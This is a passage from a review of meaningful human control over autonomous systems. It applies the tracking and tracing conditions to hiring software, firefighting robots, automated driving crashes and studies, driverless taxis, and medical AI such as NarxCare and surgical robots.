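The best reply for the tracking-and-tracing account is about risk. Suppose two companies run delivery robots that each injure about one person in a million trips, and that this risk is acceptable. At the first company, engineers read every incident report and can change the software within a day. At the second, whose robots came from a manufacturer that has gone bankrupt, nobody can alter the robots or predict what they will do on an unfamiliar street. The two fleets pose the same risk today, so neither has a control gap.

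Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could answer that the second fleet will become more dangerous as the streets change, and will then have a control gap. But the second company may discover this only after more people are hurt, and even then it can only withdraw the robots. To know that a risk is acceptable and keep it acceptable, a company needs people who understand what its robots can do, and robots whose behaviour those people can change. Tracing and tracking require much the same things.

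The risk standard also gives an awkward result in cases of misuse. The commander who launches an unlawful attack has a weapon that poses an unacceptable risk to civilians, so by this definition there is a control gap, even though the weapon does exactly what she wants. The 2018 paper's conclusion that she controls it is more natural.

However, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain how much control a machine needs better than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say only that people should set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into chair legs responds to very few human reasons, and its owner may have little idea how it works, but this hardly matters because it poses almost no risk. Designers could set the threshold according to the risk a machine poses, and demand much more responsiveness and understanding for a car than for a vacuum cleaner.

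## Turning the two conditions into design requirements

A team that knows how much control its machine needs still has to decide what to build. Engineers can't do much with an instruction as general as "make the system respond to the relevant human reasons." Since 2018, several researchers have tried to turn tracking and tracing into design requirements, and a few have tried to measure the result.

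### From conditions to criteria

As necessary conditions, tracking and tracing are either met or not. In their 2020 paper, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explicitly relaxed this and treated them as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

This makes the account more useful to designers, who can ask which of two prototypes gives people more control and can count a small improvement as progress. It also suits the subject, since a system's responsiveness and a person's understanding of it both vary by degree. The drawback is that nobody can use a criterion to rule out a system until someone decides how much is enough. People may also trade one criterion off against the other. A company might argue that its staff understand a system so well that its poor response to reasons hardly matters. The 2018 account rules out this argument because it requires a system to meet both conditions.

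*Meaningful human control*, by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft, breaks the two conditions down into four properties, which a system can have to different degrees. More of any property means more control, but a system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control. How much of each is enough depends on the setting, which designers would have to study closely.

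In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) held an online focus group with five researchers from engineering, law, human factors and computer science. All five thought designers should aim for the highest possible tracing score instead of setting a minimum threshold, partly because the scores are subjective. This is good advice for choosing between prototypes, but a fire brigade needs at least a rough minimum to decide whether to send a robot into a burning building at all.

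### Four properties and a hiring tool

Cavalcante Siebert's group included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers, designers and an ethnographic perspective. They took tracking and tracing as given, brainstormed solutions that might satisfy them, and sorted the ideas into themes. Their claim that each property is necessary therefore rests on their collective judgment, without a proof or an experiment behind it. The four properties are:

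1. The system has an explicit domain of situations in which it may morally operate, and it stays within that domain.
2. The people and the software have compatible representations of the system, its context and one another.
3. People have enough ability and authority over the system to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the software's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

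One of the paper's two running examples is a hiring tool. Applicants record video answers to set questions, and software scores them for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The software learned from interviews with current employees and their annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who reach it. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation of them. The employer wants to save money and hire a more diverse staff, and believes the software is less biased than people.

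A moral domain extends what car engineers call an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they designed a car to drive itself, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what a system *ought* to do. A person can use a hammer as a weapon, but ought to use it on nails. A team would find out which reasons matter through interviews and workshops, and then build in limits. For example, geofencing can keep a drone out of an area, and flight software can block commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe range. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and can't easily put numbers on them. People must therefore remain able to decide when the system should depart from its domain, and whether anyone should use it at all.

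This property serves both conditions because staying within the domain helps the system track moral reasons, and writing the domain down helps people see what they are responsible for. In hiring, the employer's reasons include reducing discrimination, while applicants may care about controlling how they present themselves. The software learned from people the company had already hired, so it could easily favour applicants who resemble them, which would defeat the employer's aim of a more diverse staff. The team could have the software score only the content of the answers, and use it only for jobs for which it has enough varied examples.

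Compatible representations mainly serve tracking, because a system is unlikely to respond well to a reason it represents wrongly. In hiring, competence is the most important thing to represent. An employer may understand teamwork as the ability to settle disputes, while the software has learned to associate a cheerful voice with good evaluations. Nobody could detect this difference from a score labelled "teamwork". The team could ask recruiters, employees and applicants to agree on what teamwork means in this job, and then check whether high scorers are good at it.

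For ability and authority, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from Frank Flemisch's work on human–machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. Only people can be responsible, though software can also have ability and authority. Matching responsibility to authority and ability seems to serve both conditions, because people who intervene make the system respond to their reasons, and it is fairer to blame people if they could have intervened.

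The employer has the authority to set the pass mark and choose whom to hire. But a manager who signs off the list without assessing anyone can't really exercise that authority. Even a careful manager will never see a good applicant whom the software rejected, because the list contains only applicants who passed. She would need to watch a sample of the rejected applicants' interviews, and be able to reverse the decisions, before the next round begins.

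Explicit links between human decisions and the system's actions support tracing in two directions. A forward link lets people who make a morally significant decision know at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link lets others trace something the system did back to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the 2018 condition, but think that without such links nobody could check whether a system meets that condition. The links are hard to maintain when many people and many interacting devices contribute to one result.

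For the hiring tool, the team would record who decided to train it on annual evaluations, who set the pass mark and who approved the use of facial expressions. If the company later found that the tool rejected most older applicants, it could use the record to find which decisions led to this. The record would not show how well those people understood what they were approving, but the company could check by asking them, for instance, to predict which applicants a higher pass mark would exclude.

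### Designing the organisation as well

Two other frameworks, both developed for autonomous weapons, would lead a team to spend more time on the organisation around the software. In 2021 Steven Umbrello proposed describing a system at two levels of abstraction and connecting the descriptions. One level covers the whole process of planning and target identification, in which different people control different parts. The other covers the engineering of the weapon and how its behaviour responds to those people's reasons.

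A team that followed Umbrello would map the whole hiring process before writing any requirements for the software. It might then notice that the managers who write the annual evaluations also shape the software, which learns from their judgments. These managers probably don't think of themselves as its designers, and may write less carefully than they would if they knew it learned from their evaluations.

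Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework for comprehensive human oversight in the same year. It combines technical controls, the practices of the people who use the system, and governance by institutions, each considered before, during and after deployment. A team could draw this as a grid of nine cells and look for empty ones. The hiring company might have tested its software before release and trained its recruiters to use it, but a rejected applicant might have no independent body to complain to. A team that checked only the four properties could miss this gap, because a company might satisfy them to a fair degree without being accountable to anyone outside it.

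### Measuring control in a simulated fire

These frameworks help a team find missing controls, but they don't measure how well the existing ones work. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tried to measure this in a simulation based on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its firefighting robot. They recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts, 51 of them aged 25 to 34. Each participant supervised two software agents in turn as they searched 14 offices for victims.

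The agents estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, such as whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim, on a scale from 0 to 6. The less autonomous agent handed decisions above 3.5 to the participant, and the more autonomous one handed over only those above 5.0. Participants could always take a decision back or give it to the agent. Depending on their group, they saw no further explanation, a chart of the features that had affected the estimate, or the possible consequences of each option.

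The researchers measured five aspects of control, put each on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the lowest as the participant's control score. This partly preserves the original conditions, because a participant can't make up for poor understanding with a high score for feeling in control.

| Aspect of control | How the researchers measured it | How often it set the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise of control | Seven survey questions, on matters such as time pressure | 19% |
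| Involvement | Questions about the situation during pauses | 19% |
| Understanding of the agent | Questions about the agent's behaviour during pauses | 39% |
| Interaction with the agent | A log of when participants did and did not intervene | 10% |
| Understanding of responsibility | Two survey questions about who was morally responsible | 12% |

Control scores were significantly but modestly higher with the less autonomous agent. Participants also trusted that agent more on moral matters and overrode it less. The type of explanation had no significant effect on control scores, but participants who saw the possible consequences took more decisions back from the agents. With the more autonomous agent, they did this more often as decisions became more sensitive, beyond about 4.1 on the scale, while the other groups showed no such trend. This may be the most useful result for the tracking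 condition, because it suggests that a good explanation can make the people in a system more responsive to moral reasons.

The difference in control scores is harder to interpret, because it partly reflects how Verhagen and colleagues scored interventions. With the more autonomous agent, participants lost points if they failed to take over decisions rated between 4.2 and 5.0. The less autonomous agent had already handed those decisions over, so a participant who never intervened would have received full marks for interaction. The interaction score determined the control score in 19% of cases with the more autonomous agent, but in only 1% with the less autonomous one. The experiment doesn't show that participants supervised the less autonomous agent any better, though a design that requires less vigilance may still give people more control.

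One agent left people 71% of the decisions and the other left them 19%, but only 38 of the 72 participants noticed how the agents differed. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Nearly half the participants missed a difference this large during a one-hour study, so a company can't assume that its staff will notice when a software update changes how many decisions they make.

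### What a checklist or a score can miss

*Human-controllable AI*, a December 2025 survey by Chengke Liu and Wei Xu, finds no consensus on how to put meaningful human control into practice. It describes such control as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, and recommends dividing authority by risk. Software could make routine decisions alone, but would need human supervision for moderately risky ones and would only support people in high-risk ones, such as those in robotic surgery. A team could apply this rule immediately, but it again defines control by the person's position in the loop, so it has the same weaknesses as other loop-based oversight.

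A checklist based on the four properties has a different weakness. It mostly records what the team has done, whereas tracking concerns what a system would do in situations that have not yet occurred. The hiring team could hold its workshops, write down its moral domain and log every decision, and still not know how the software would score an applicant with a stammer. The team could test this by having actors record the same answers with and without a stammer, but such tests cover only the differences that someone thinks to try. For untested differences, the team could have the software pass unfamiliar cases to a recruiter, but the software would first have to detect that a case is unfamiliar.

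The experts in the 2024 focus group also warned against judging control by a single outcome, good or bad. Verhagen and colleagues therefore recommended running many simulations and interviewing operators afterwards to learn why they failed to intervene. An operator who received too much information needs a better interface, while one who didn't recognise a moral problem may need more training.

Someone also has to decide whose reasons go into the requirements. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want an inclusive process, but their properties include no procedure for settling conflicts, unlike the two-rule algorithm for cars. The employer pays for the hiring tool and can attend every workshop, while most future applicants don't yet know that they will apply. Labour unions or disability organisations could speak for some of them, and the team could record which objections it rejected and why.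 These steps would show who made the decision, though they wouldn't make it fair.

The firefighting experiment involved a similar choice. Its standard for a correct intervention came from a survey of 54 people, whose comfort with letting a machine decide turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. Expert firefighters helped choose the features in the survey but did not set that threshold. A team that gave more weight to the judgment of firefighters or fire survivors might have set a different standard and obtained different control scores.

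Scores based on people's feelings can mislead in another way. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, found that drivers in a simulator tended to report more control when they had reacted more slowly to a failure. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) proposes supplementing experienced control with measures of whether people had the expertise, time and awareness to make a sound moral decision, and whether the team's behaviour matched their values. Researchers could assess the match by asking people afterwards, although people may judge the same decision more kindly if it happened to turn out well.

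Even if the score is a good measure, a team that treats it as a target could probably raise it in the fire simulation by giving people more decisions, and keep doing so until they had too many to consider properly. Reporting only the final score would also hide what needs fixing. Verhagen and colleagues compare an overloaded operator, whose final score is 0, with an inexperienced one, whose final score is 2. The overloaded operator lacks only the ability to interact with the robot, which the designers might restore by having the robot send fewer messages. The inexperienced operator is weak on three aspects of control and may need much more help, despite the higher score.

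## Automated driving and the handover to the driver

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, thinks automated driving may have attracted more research applying the account than any other area outside weapons. Automated cars also pose a problem that hiring tools do not, because the driver and the car may swap roles several times in one journey.

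### Who has to watch and who has to take over

SAE International, a body that sets engineering standards, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Most questions about control concern levels 2 to 4.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the automation cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The driver, all the time | The driver, possibly without any warning |
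| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | The car | The driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions | The car | Nobody has to, because the car can stop safely by itself |

Most of the systems on sale are at level 2, according to George and colleagues. A handover at level 3 normally begins with a request to the driver, but at level 2 there may be no request, because the automation can fail without detecting that anything is wrong, which engineers call a silent failure.

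### The fatal crash of 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a highway near Williston, Florida. Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, was steering and controlling the speed. A truck coming the other way turned left across the road, and the car hit the side of its trailer and passed underneath. The impact tore off the car's roof, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), gives the car's speed just before impact as 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated. The two drivers could have seen each other in time to act, but neither acted.

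Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that the car mistook the truck for a piece of the sky, which suggests that a system meant to recognise such trucks made an error. According to New Equipment Digest, investigators found instead that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and could not do so. Engineers can know about such a limit before the car goes on sale, whereas they might not have foreseen a single recognition error.

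According to NHTSA (2018), the US road safety regulator, Tesla also intended Autopilot for limited-access highways, which normally have no crossing traffic, and did not mean it to replace the driver. But the driver was still able to use it on a road where trucks could turn across his lane. The NTSB's chairman said that safeguards should have prevented this, according to *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, by the European road safety organisation ETSC.

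Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect knowledge and responsibility to be split in automated driving, as they are between the programmers and commanders in their weapon example. A manufacturer may know what its car can't do, and how badly people supervise automation, but pass the responsibility to drivers by having them accept terms and conditions. The drivers know they are responsible but overestimate the car or their own ability to take over.

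The investigation only partly confirms this analysis. The NTSB's probable cause includes the driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation", but that doesn't establish what he believed about the car. People can know that a system has limits and still stop watching after many uneventful hours. If that happened here, he may have understood enough to meet the 2018 condition, and another warning in the manual would probably not have saved him. The 2021 version of the condition covers this case better, because it also requires the capacity to do what one's role demands.

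The car failed the tracking condition more clearly. It would have obeyed the brake pedal, but it did not serve the driver's plan to arrive safely. When he failed to react to the truck, the car didn't slow down. It was also driving 9 mph over the speed limit, so it wasn't responding to the legislators' reasons either. Tesla could have improved the tracking without teaching the car to recognise trucks, for instance by making Autopilot unavailable on that road or having it stop the car once the driver had stopped paying attention. The NTSB concluded that the design "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and that this contributed to his overreliance.

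Another official inquiry focused less on the design. *Reliance on autonomous systems the cause of fatal Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* (2017), an article in the trucking magazine CCJ, reports that the Department of Transportation blamed the car driver's inattention. The NTSB listed both the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as causes. Under its own rules, the NTSB does not assign blame, so its findings leave open who deserves it.

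In March 2019, another Tesla with Autopilot engaged struck a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*). After the first crash, people at Tesla could foresee a collision with a crossing truck and had reason to consider specific precautions, such as restricting the roads where Autopilot would run. This makes responsibility for the second crash easier to trace to decisions at the company, although it does not show how much the driver contributed.

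### How a jury divided responsibility

A court had to divide responsibility for a different Florida crash, in Key Largo in April 2019. A driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Tesla ran through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed.

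In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla, facing a total of about $243 million, said it would appeal.

The verdict fits the idea that a driver's inattention does not relieve a manufacturer of responsibility. However, the tracking-and-tracing account gives no method for working out percentages. It also requires an individual who meets both parts of the tracing condition, which the jury did not have to find. A company can owe damages even if no single employee does. The verdict may therefore provide compensation without closing the culpability gap, although punitive damages express something close to blame.

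Tesla's argument about the accelerator is a good test of tracking. If the driver was pressing the pedal while he looked for his phone, the car was following his most proximal input rather than his plan to get home without hurting anyone. A car that gave priority to the plan would have braked. But it would also have to override drivers who press the accelerator for a good reason, such as to get out of another vehicle's way, so its designers would need evidence that it could distinguish these situations.

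### Why the handover is hard

George and colleagues describe level 2 automation as a paradox, because drivers must stay constantly attentive while having much less to do. Like other people who only monitor a machine, they tend to lose attention. Their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, also tends to weaken as automation increases. People who feel they did not cause an action are less likely to accept moral responsibility for its results.

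At 74 mph a car covers about 33 metres every second, so a driver who has been reading a message and needs two seconds to look up and understand the situation travels about 66 metres before touching the brake. The driver may also swerve to avoid something and hit a motorcycle in the next lane, which they would probably have known about if they had been steering all along.

A request to take over helps only if it comes early enough. In the 0.2 seconds of warning before the Herzberg crash, a car going 40 mph would have travelled less than four metres. A silent failure gives no warning, so the driver has to notice the problem as well as solve it.

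### What drivers feel and what the car does

Drivers' own reports might show whether a car responds to their reasons. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 Tesla owners who were trying out the company's Full Self-Driving Beta software, a level 2 system despite its name. A search program found passages where drivers mentioned accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane close to words such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Adding up their counts for the four tasks gives these totals:

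| What the driver reported | The car did what the driver wanted | The car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers reported feeling unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But they also felt safe in 13 cases where it had failed, and their explanations differed. One driver kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking, so the driver and the car together tracked the driver's reasons even though the car alone did not. Another driver doubted the car's choice of lane, saw ten seconds later that it was the faster one, and came to assume that the car's decisions were better than their own. This attitude is riskier, because it could lead a driver to ignore a real mistake.

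These figures probably make feelings and tracking look more closely connected than they are. The researchers inferred both from the same remarks, and a driver frightened by a manoeuvre is likely to describe it as unwanted. The participants were recruited through social media and from a single test programme. Suryana and colleagues also considered only the driver's reasons, so a car that sped because its driver wanted to would count as a success.

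The simulator study by George and colleagues, published in May 2026, recorded drivers' behaviour as well as their feelings. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited at Delft, wore virtual reality headsets and steered a car that kept to 50 km/h. Each completed one manual and eight automated trials, and each trial lasted about 103 seconds. They had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the oncoming lane. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened.

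The automation used either shared or traded control. With shared control, the driver and the automation steered together, and the driver could feel the automation's force on the wheel. With traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough to take over completely, and it began to take back the steering after the driver had relaxed for a second. After each trial, participants rated seven statements, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The researchers also recorded nine measures of behaviour, including reaction time and how close the car came to hitting the motorcycle.

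Participants reacted 1.33 standard deviations later with traded control than with shared control, and came 0.35 standard deviations closer to a collision. Their peak force on the wheel was also higher. The difference in reaction times is hard to interpret, because the researchers measured when the driver's force first opposed the automation's with shared control, but when the driver took over with traded control. The difference in closeness to a collision is smaller but does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that an all-or-nothing handover makes failures more dangerous. Four participants also mentioned the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers.

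The link between behaviour and experience was much weaker than the researchers expected. The data confirmed only one of the 15 relationships they predicted: the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. But the car did not understand any driver's intentions, because it followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by softening the steering, without making the car any more responsive to their reasons.

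Contrary to the prediction, drivers felt more in control when they had reacted more slowly. Complacency might explain this, but it fits poorly with the comparison of the two modes, because participants tended to report more control with shared steering and also reacted faster with it. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. A designer who relied on drivers' ratings could therefore end up preferring a car that drivers correct only at the last moment.

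Participants felt highly responsible in both modes. The researchers had told them that the automation might cause collisions and that they had to intervene, and this seems to have been enough. So it may be easy to make drivers accept responsibility, which is half of the tracing condition, without making them able to prevent a crash. George and colleagues tested only 24 participants, who each drove for about 14 minutes, and they present the results mainly as a trial of their method. The experiment was also too short to show what happens after months of uneventful driving, when overreliance is probably a greater danger.

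### Measuring whether a driving model responds to reasons

The most direct way to test tracking is to change the reasons that a car has to respond to, which neither study did. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE-Drive* with three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that interprets images as well as text. They based their scene on a video of a Tesla stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road, where a double solid line prohibited crossing into the empty opposite lane. Researchers had earlier consulted experts, most of whom recommended overtaking anyway.

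Each model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. In some versions its instructions included 13 kinds of human reasons, such as legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness, and told it to put avoiding physical harm first. The researchers ran each version 30 times and counted how often the model overtook:

| Instructions | Largest model | Medium | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
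| Human reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Human reasons, thinking step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Human reasons, comparing the two options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The reasons clearly affected what the two larger models did. But a model might overtake more often just because a long list of considerations makes it less strict about rules. So the researchers added an oncoming car and varied the situation, using the largest model and asking it to compare the two options. They tested 120 combinations of circumstances, again with 30 runs each, and fitted this equation for the probability *p* of overtaking:

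ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.953 + 3.015*T* + 1.330*B* − 0.872*U* − 0.049*F* − 4.184*L*

Here *T* is the time until the car would meet the oncoming one, and *F* is how long it has followed the cyclist, both scaled from 0 to 1. The other letters are 1 if there is a vehicle behind (*B*), if the passenger is in a hurry (*U*) or if the model may give only a short explanation (*L*), and 0 otherwise. When they are all 0, *p* is 12.4%. Changing one at a time gives these results:

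| Change | Effect on the odds of overtaking | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7 | Multiplied by 20.4 | 74.3% |
| A vehicle behind | Multiplied by 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | Multiplied by 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Following for 24 seconds instead of 12 | No significant effect | 11.9% |
| Only a short explanation allowed | Multiplied by 0.015 | 0.2% |

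Suryana and colleagues see this as evidence that the model responds to human reasons, though unevenly. The effect of the oncoming car supports them, since a larger gap makes overtaking safer. But a passenger's hurry, which is a weak reason to overtake, made the model overtake less, and a long wait behind a cyclist, which is uncomfortable for the cyclist, had no significant effect. A system that tracks reasons has to change its behaviour in the right direction, so a statistically significant change is not enough.

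The length of the explanation had the largest effect, although it is no reason for or against overtaking. Like the snow in the wolf and husky photos, it is an irrelevant feature that changes the answer. The model took about 17 to 20 seconds to answer with a long explanation and 4 to 6 seconds with a short one, so a real car would probably need the short version. With short explanations, the model almost never overtook when another car was approaching.

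An earlier comparison in the same paper is more worrying. With no limit on the length of its responses, the model overtook in 23 of 30 runs with no other traffic, but in 28 of 30 with a car approaching 8.5 seconds away. The researchers count the second result as strong agreement with the experts, but the experts had recommended overtaking when the opposite lane was empty. Newer models might do better, and researchers could test them with the same method. For now, the study gives stronger evidence that tracking can be measured than that driving models do it well.

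### Driverless taxis and remote staff

If drivers are poor supervisors, removing the driver might improve control, which would fit Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's claim that more automation can give people more control. The driver in the 2016 crash had a steering wheel and pedals but did not use them to avoid the truck. A driverless taxi that reliably stops for crossing trucks and obeys the speed limit would serve its passenger's plan to arrive safely much better than his car did, even though she has no pedals.

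The passenger in a driverless taxi has little control over it, since she only chooses where it goes. The engineers, the operating company and the legislators have more. So the claim is plausible for human control as a whole, but the tracing condition then requires at least one of these people to understand the taxi and accept responsibility for it. If a company removes the driver without assigning that role to anyone, it also loses the person most likely to notice a problem.

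Remote staff can fill part of this role. Calvert places a remote supervisor on the boundary between proximal and distal control, because the supervisor is outside the car but can directly influence what it does. He sees the supervisor as a possible backup if the joint control of the user and the machine fails. His framework is theoretical and includes no data on taxis, but we can test the idea on a few invented cases.

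Suppose an automated taxi stops at a flooded street and a remote worker has to decide whether it should go through. The worker sees from the camera images that the water is too deep and chooses another route. This works well because the taxi can wait for the decision. If a child runs into the road, there is no time for that, and the taxi's own software has to respond as the engineers intended. Remote staff therefore add control mainly where stopping is safe. If they steer the taxi themselves, they face much the same handover problem as a driver, plus the delay of the connection.

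The number of staff also matters. Suppose 10 workers look after 200 taxis, and a power cut switches off the city's traffic lights. If every taxi requests help at once and each request takes 30 seconds, the last taxi waits 10 minutes and may block an ambulance during that time. The same workers might have seemed more than enough on an ordinary day. Employing more people would not solve the problem of failures that a taxi does not detect, because the taxi would not request help.

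Calvert's framework is useful here because it covers the people who could fix such problems. It places the user, the machine and the remote supervisor close to the driving, designers and user training further away, and regulators and society furthest away. He distinguishes two ways to improve control over time. In proximal updating, the driver or the machine learns from experience. In distal updating, people outside the car decide to change it or to retrain its users, as when a manufacturer issues new software after a crash. After the power cut, the company could update its taxis to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, and the city could require enough staff to clear a junction within a minute.

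Proximal updating, which Calvert treats as a way to increase control, can also reduce it. One Tesla driver interviewed for the 2024 study said he got more comfortable the more he drove with the system, and people may learn from such experience to stop watching. A machine that learns on the road can also come to behave differently from the version its engineers tested. A taxi company could guard against this by testing each learned change before the whole fleet adopts it, and by telling the remote staff what has changed before they answer the next request.

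## Clinical decision support and diagnostic AI

Most medical AI only gives advice, unlike a driverless taxi, which acts by itself. Software may estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or mark a suspicious area on a scan, but a clinician usually makes the decision and signs for it. The clinician may have little time and no good way to check the advice, so control may be harder than it seems with a qualified person always involved.

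Patients' reasons also vary more than those of pedestrians, who all want to avoid being hit by the car. Two patients with the same tumour may reasonably want different treatments, because one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants to stay out of hospital. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) count the importance of individual preferences among the main differences between medicine and autonomous weapons. They add that many people contribute to a medical decision, often without knowing its likely consequences, and that failing to act can also do severe harm.

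### What the health literature takes from the account

Hille and colleagues reviewed publications up to September 2021 that mention meaningful human control in connection with health. Of the 42 they found, 28 contained only one or two paragraphs on the subject. Only eight mentioned tracking or tracing, although those that discussed the conditions for control agreed that these two were central. Some referred to tracing without making clear that it requires someone to understand the system.

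The publications mostly named clinicians as the people in control (25 mentions, compared with five for patients and four for designers). Very few passages named anyone who should check whether control exists. Hille and colleagues therefore divide the work into enabling control, enacting it and evaluating it. Evaluation is a useful addition because neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition specifies who must verify that a system meets it.

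They also describe two gaps. The theoretical gap is that nobody has worked out what makes control meaningful in particular medical settings. The labelling gap arises when a hospital treats "under meaningful human control" as proof that a system is acceptable to use, although a system can be under control and still be irresponsible to use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree, since they count the unlawful commander's weapon as under control. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, object that the review itself does not specify when medical AI would be under control.

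The work on surgical robots is more specific. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, ask what a surgeon needs at each level of robot autonomy that existing systems have reached:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements, with less tremor | Time to see whether the robot's movements match their intentions |
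| 1 | Corrects movements, for example by resisting entry to a forbidden area | The time, information and power to override a correction |
| 2 | Performs a task that the surgeon has selected | The ability to monitor the task and step in |
| 3 | Proposes a strategy for the task | An understanding of the proposed strategies, and time to compare them |

Robots at the same level of autonomy can need different amounts of supervision. ROBODOC mills bone, which is rigid, so engineers can predict the surroundings well. STAR has stitched the intestine of an anaesthetised pig, which moves with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon would have to watch the robot more closely.

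Ficuciello and colleagues also find two conflicts between meaningful human control and the patient's benefit. Automation could let less experienced surgeons perform microsurgery, but perhaps only highly experienced ones could supervise it properly. A robot might also stop severe bleeding from an aneurysm faster than a surgeon could approve each step, so Ficuciello and colleagues consider giving up meaningful human control in such emergencies.

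The tracking-and-tracing account does not require that concession, because people can exercise control in advance, as the commander does with Wood's anti-tank weapon. Surgeons and engineers could decide when the robot may act, limit it to stabilising the patient, and test it thoroughly.

### Whose reasons the tool should track

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to NarxCare, software that gives patients in the United States a score for their risk of opioid misuse. Its full method is not public, but according to a 2022 analysis they cite, the score depends partly on a patient's criminal record, whether they have experienced sexual assault, and how far they travel to a doctor or pharmacy. People in rural areas often travel far for ordinary reasons. In another study they cite, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently visiting too many doctors and pharmacies had cancer.

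In one case, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of her high score, without letting her explain why she needed pain relief. It later turned out that her record included her pet's medication.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which a patient's reasons can fail to reach the system. Doctors may treat her as a source of data and never ask for her account. If doctors repeatedly disbelieve her, she may lose confidence in her ability to give one. Or she may be able to explain but keep quiet because she expects them to dismiss her. The woman with endometriosis illustrates the first. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio have less evidence for the other two and rely partly on plausible assumptions about patients in this position.

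Officially, NarxCare only advises doctors, but a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score may face legal liability and even lose her licence. The safest course for her is to follow the score, whatever she thinks the patient needs.

The system responds to the reasons of its supporters, who wanted fewer opioid prescriptions and count a fall in prescriptions as success, but it responds to too few people's reasons. Although Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that institutions may mistake the dominant reasons for the relevant ones, they give no rule for resolving conflicts. The two-rule algorithm for cars would not help, because it would rank a general prescribing rule above a particular patient's needs, just as it ranked the speed limit above the bleeding passenger's needs.

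It may help to ask which questions each party's reasons should settle. The clinician judges which treatments are medically acceptable, so a patient's wish for a dangerous dose isn't decisive. If several treatments are acceptable, the patient's preference should decide between them. A guideline sets a default, but the clinician can depart from it for a stated reason, such as cancer pain. A hospital may have to limit what it offers because of cost, but it shouldn't hide that limit in a score meant to measure one patient's risk. The developer can restrict what the tool is used for, but its commercial interests should not influence treatment. Clinicians will still disagree about what is acceptable, but this division makes clear which party has to justify each decision.

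### A mammogram from supplier to patient

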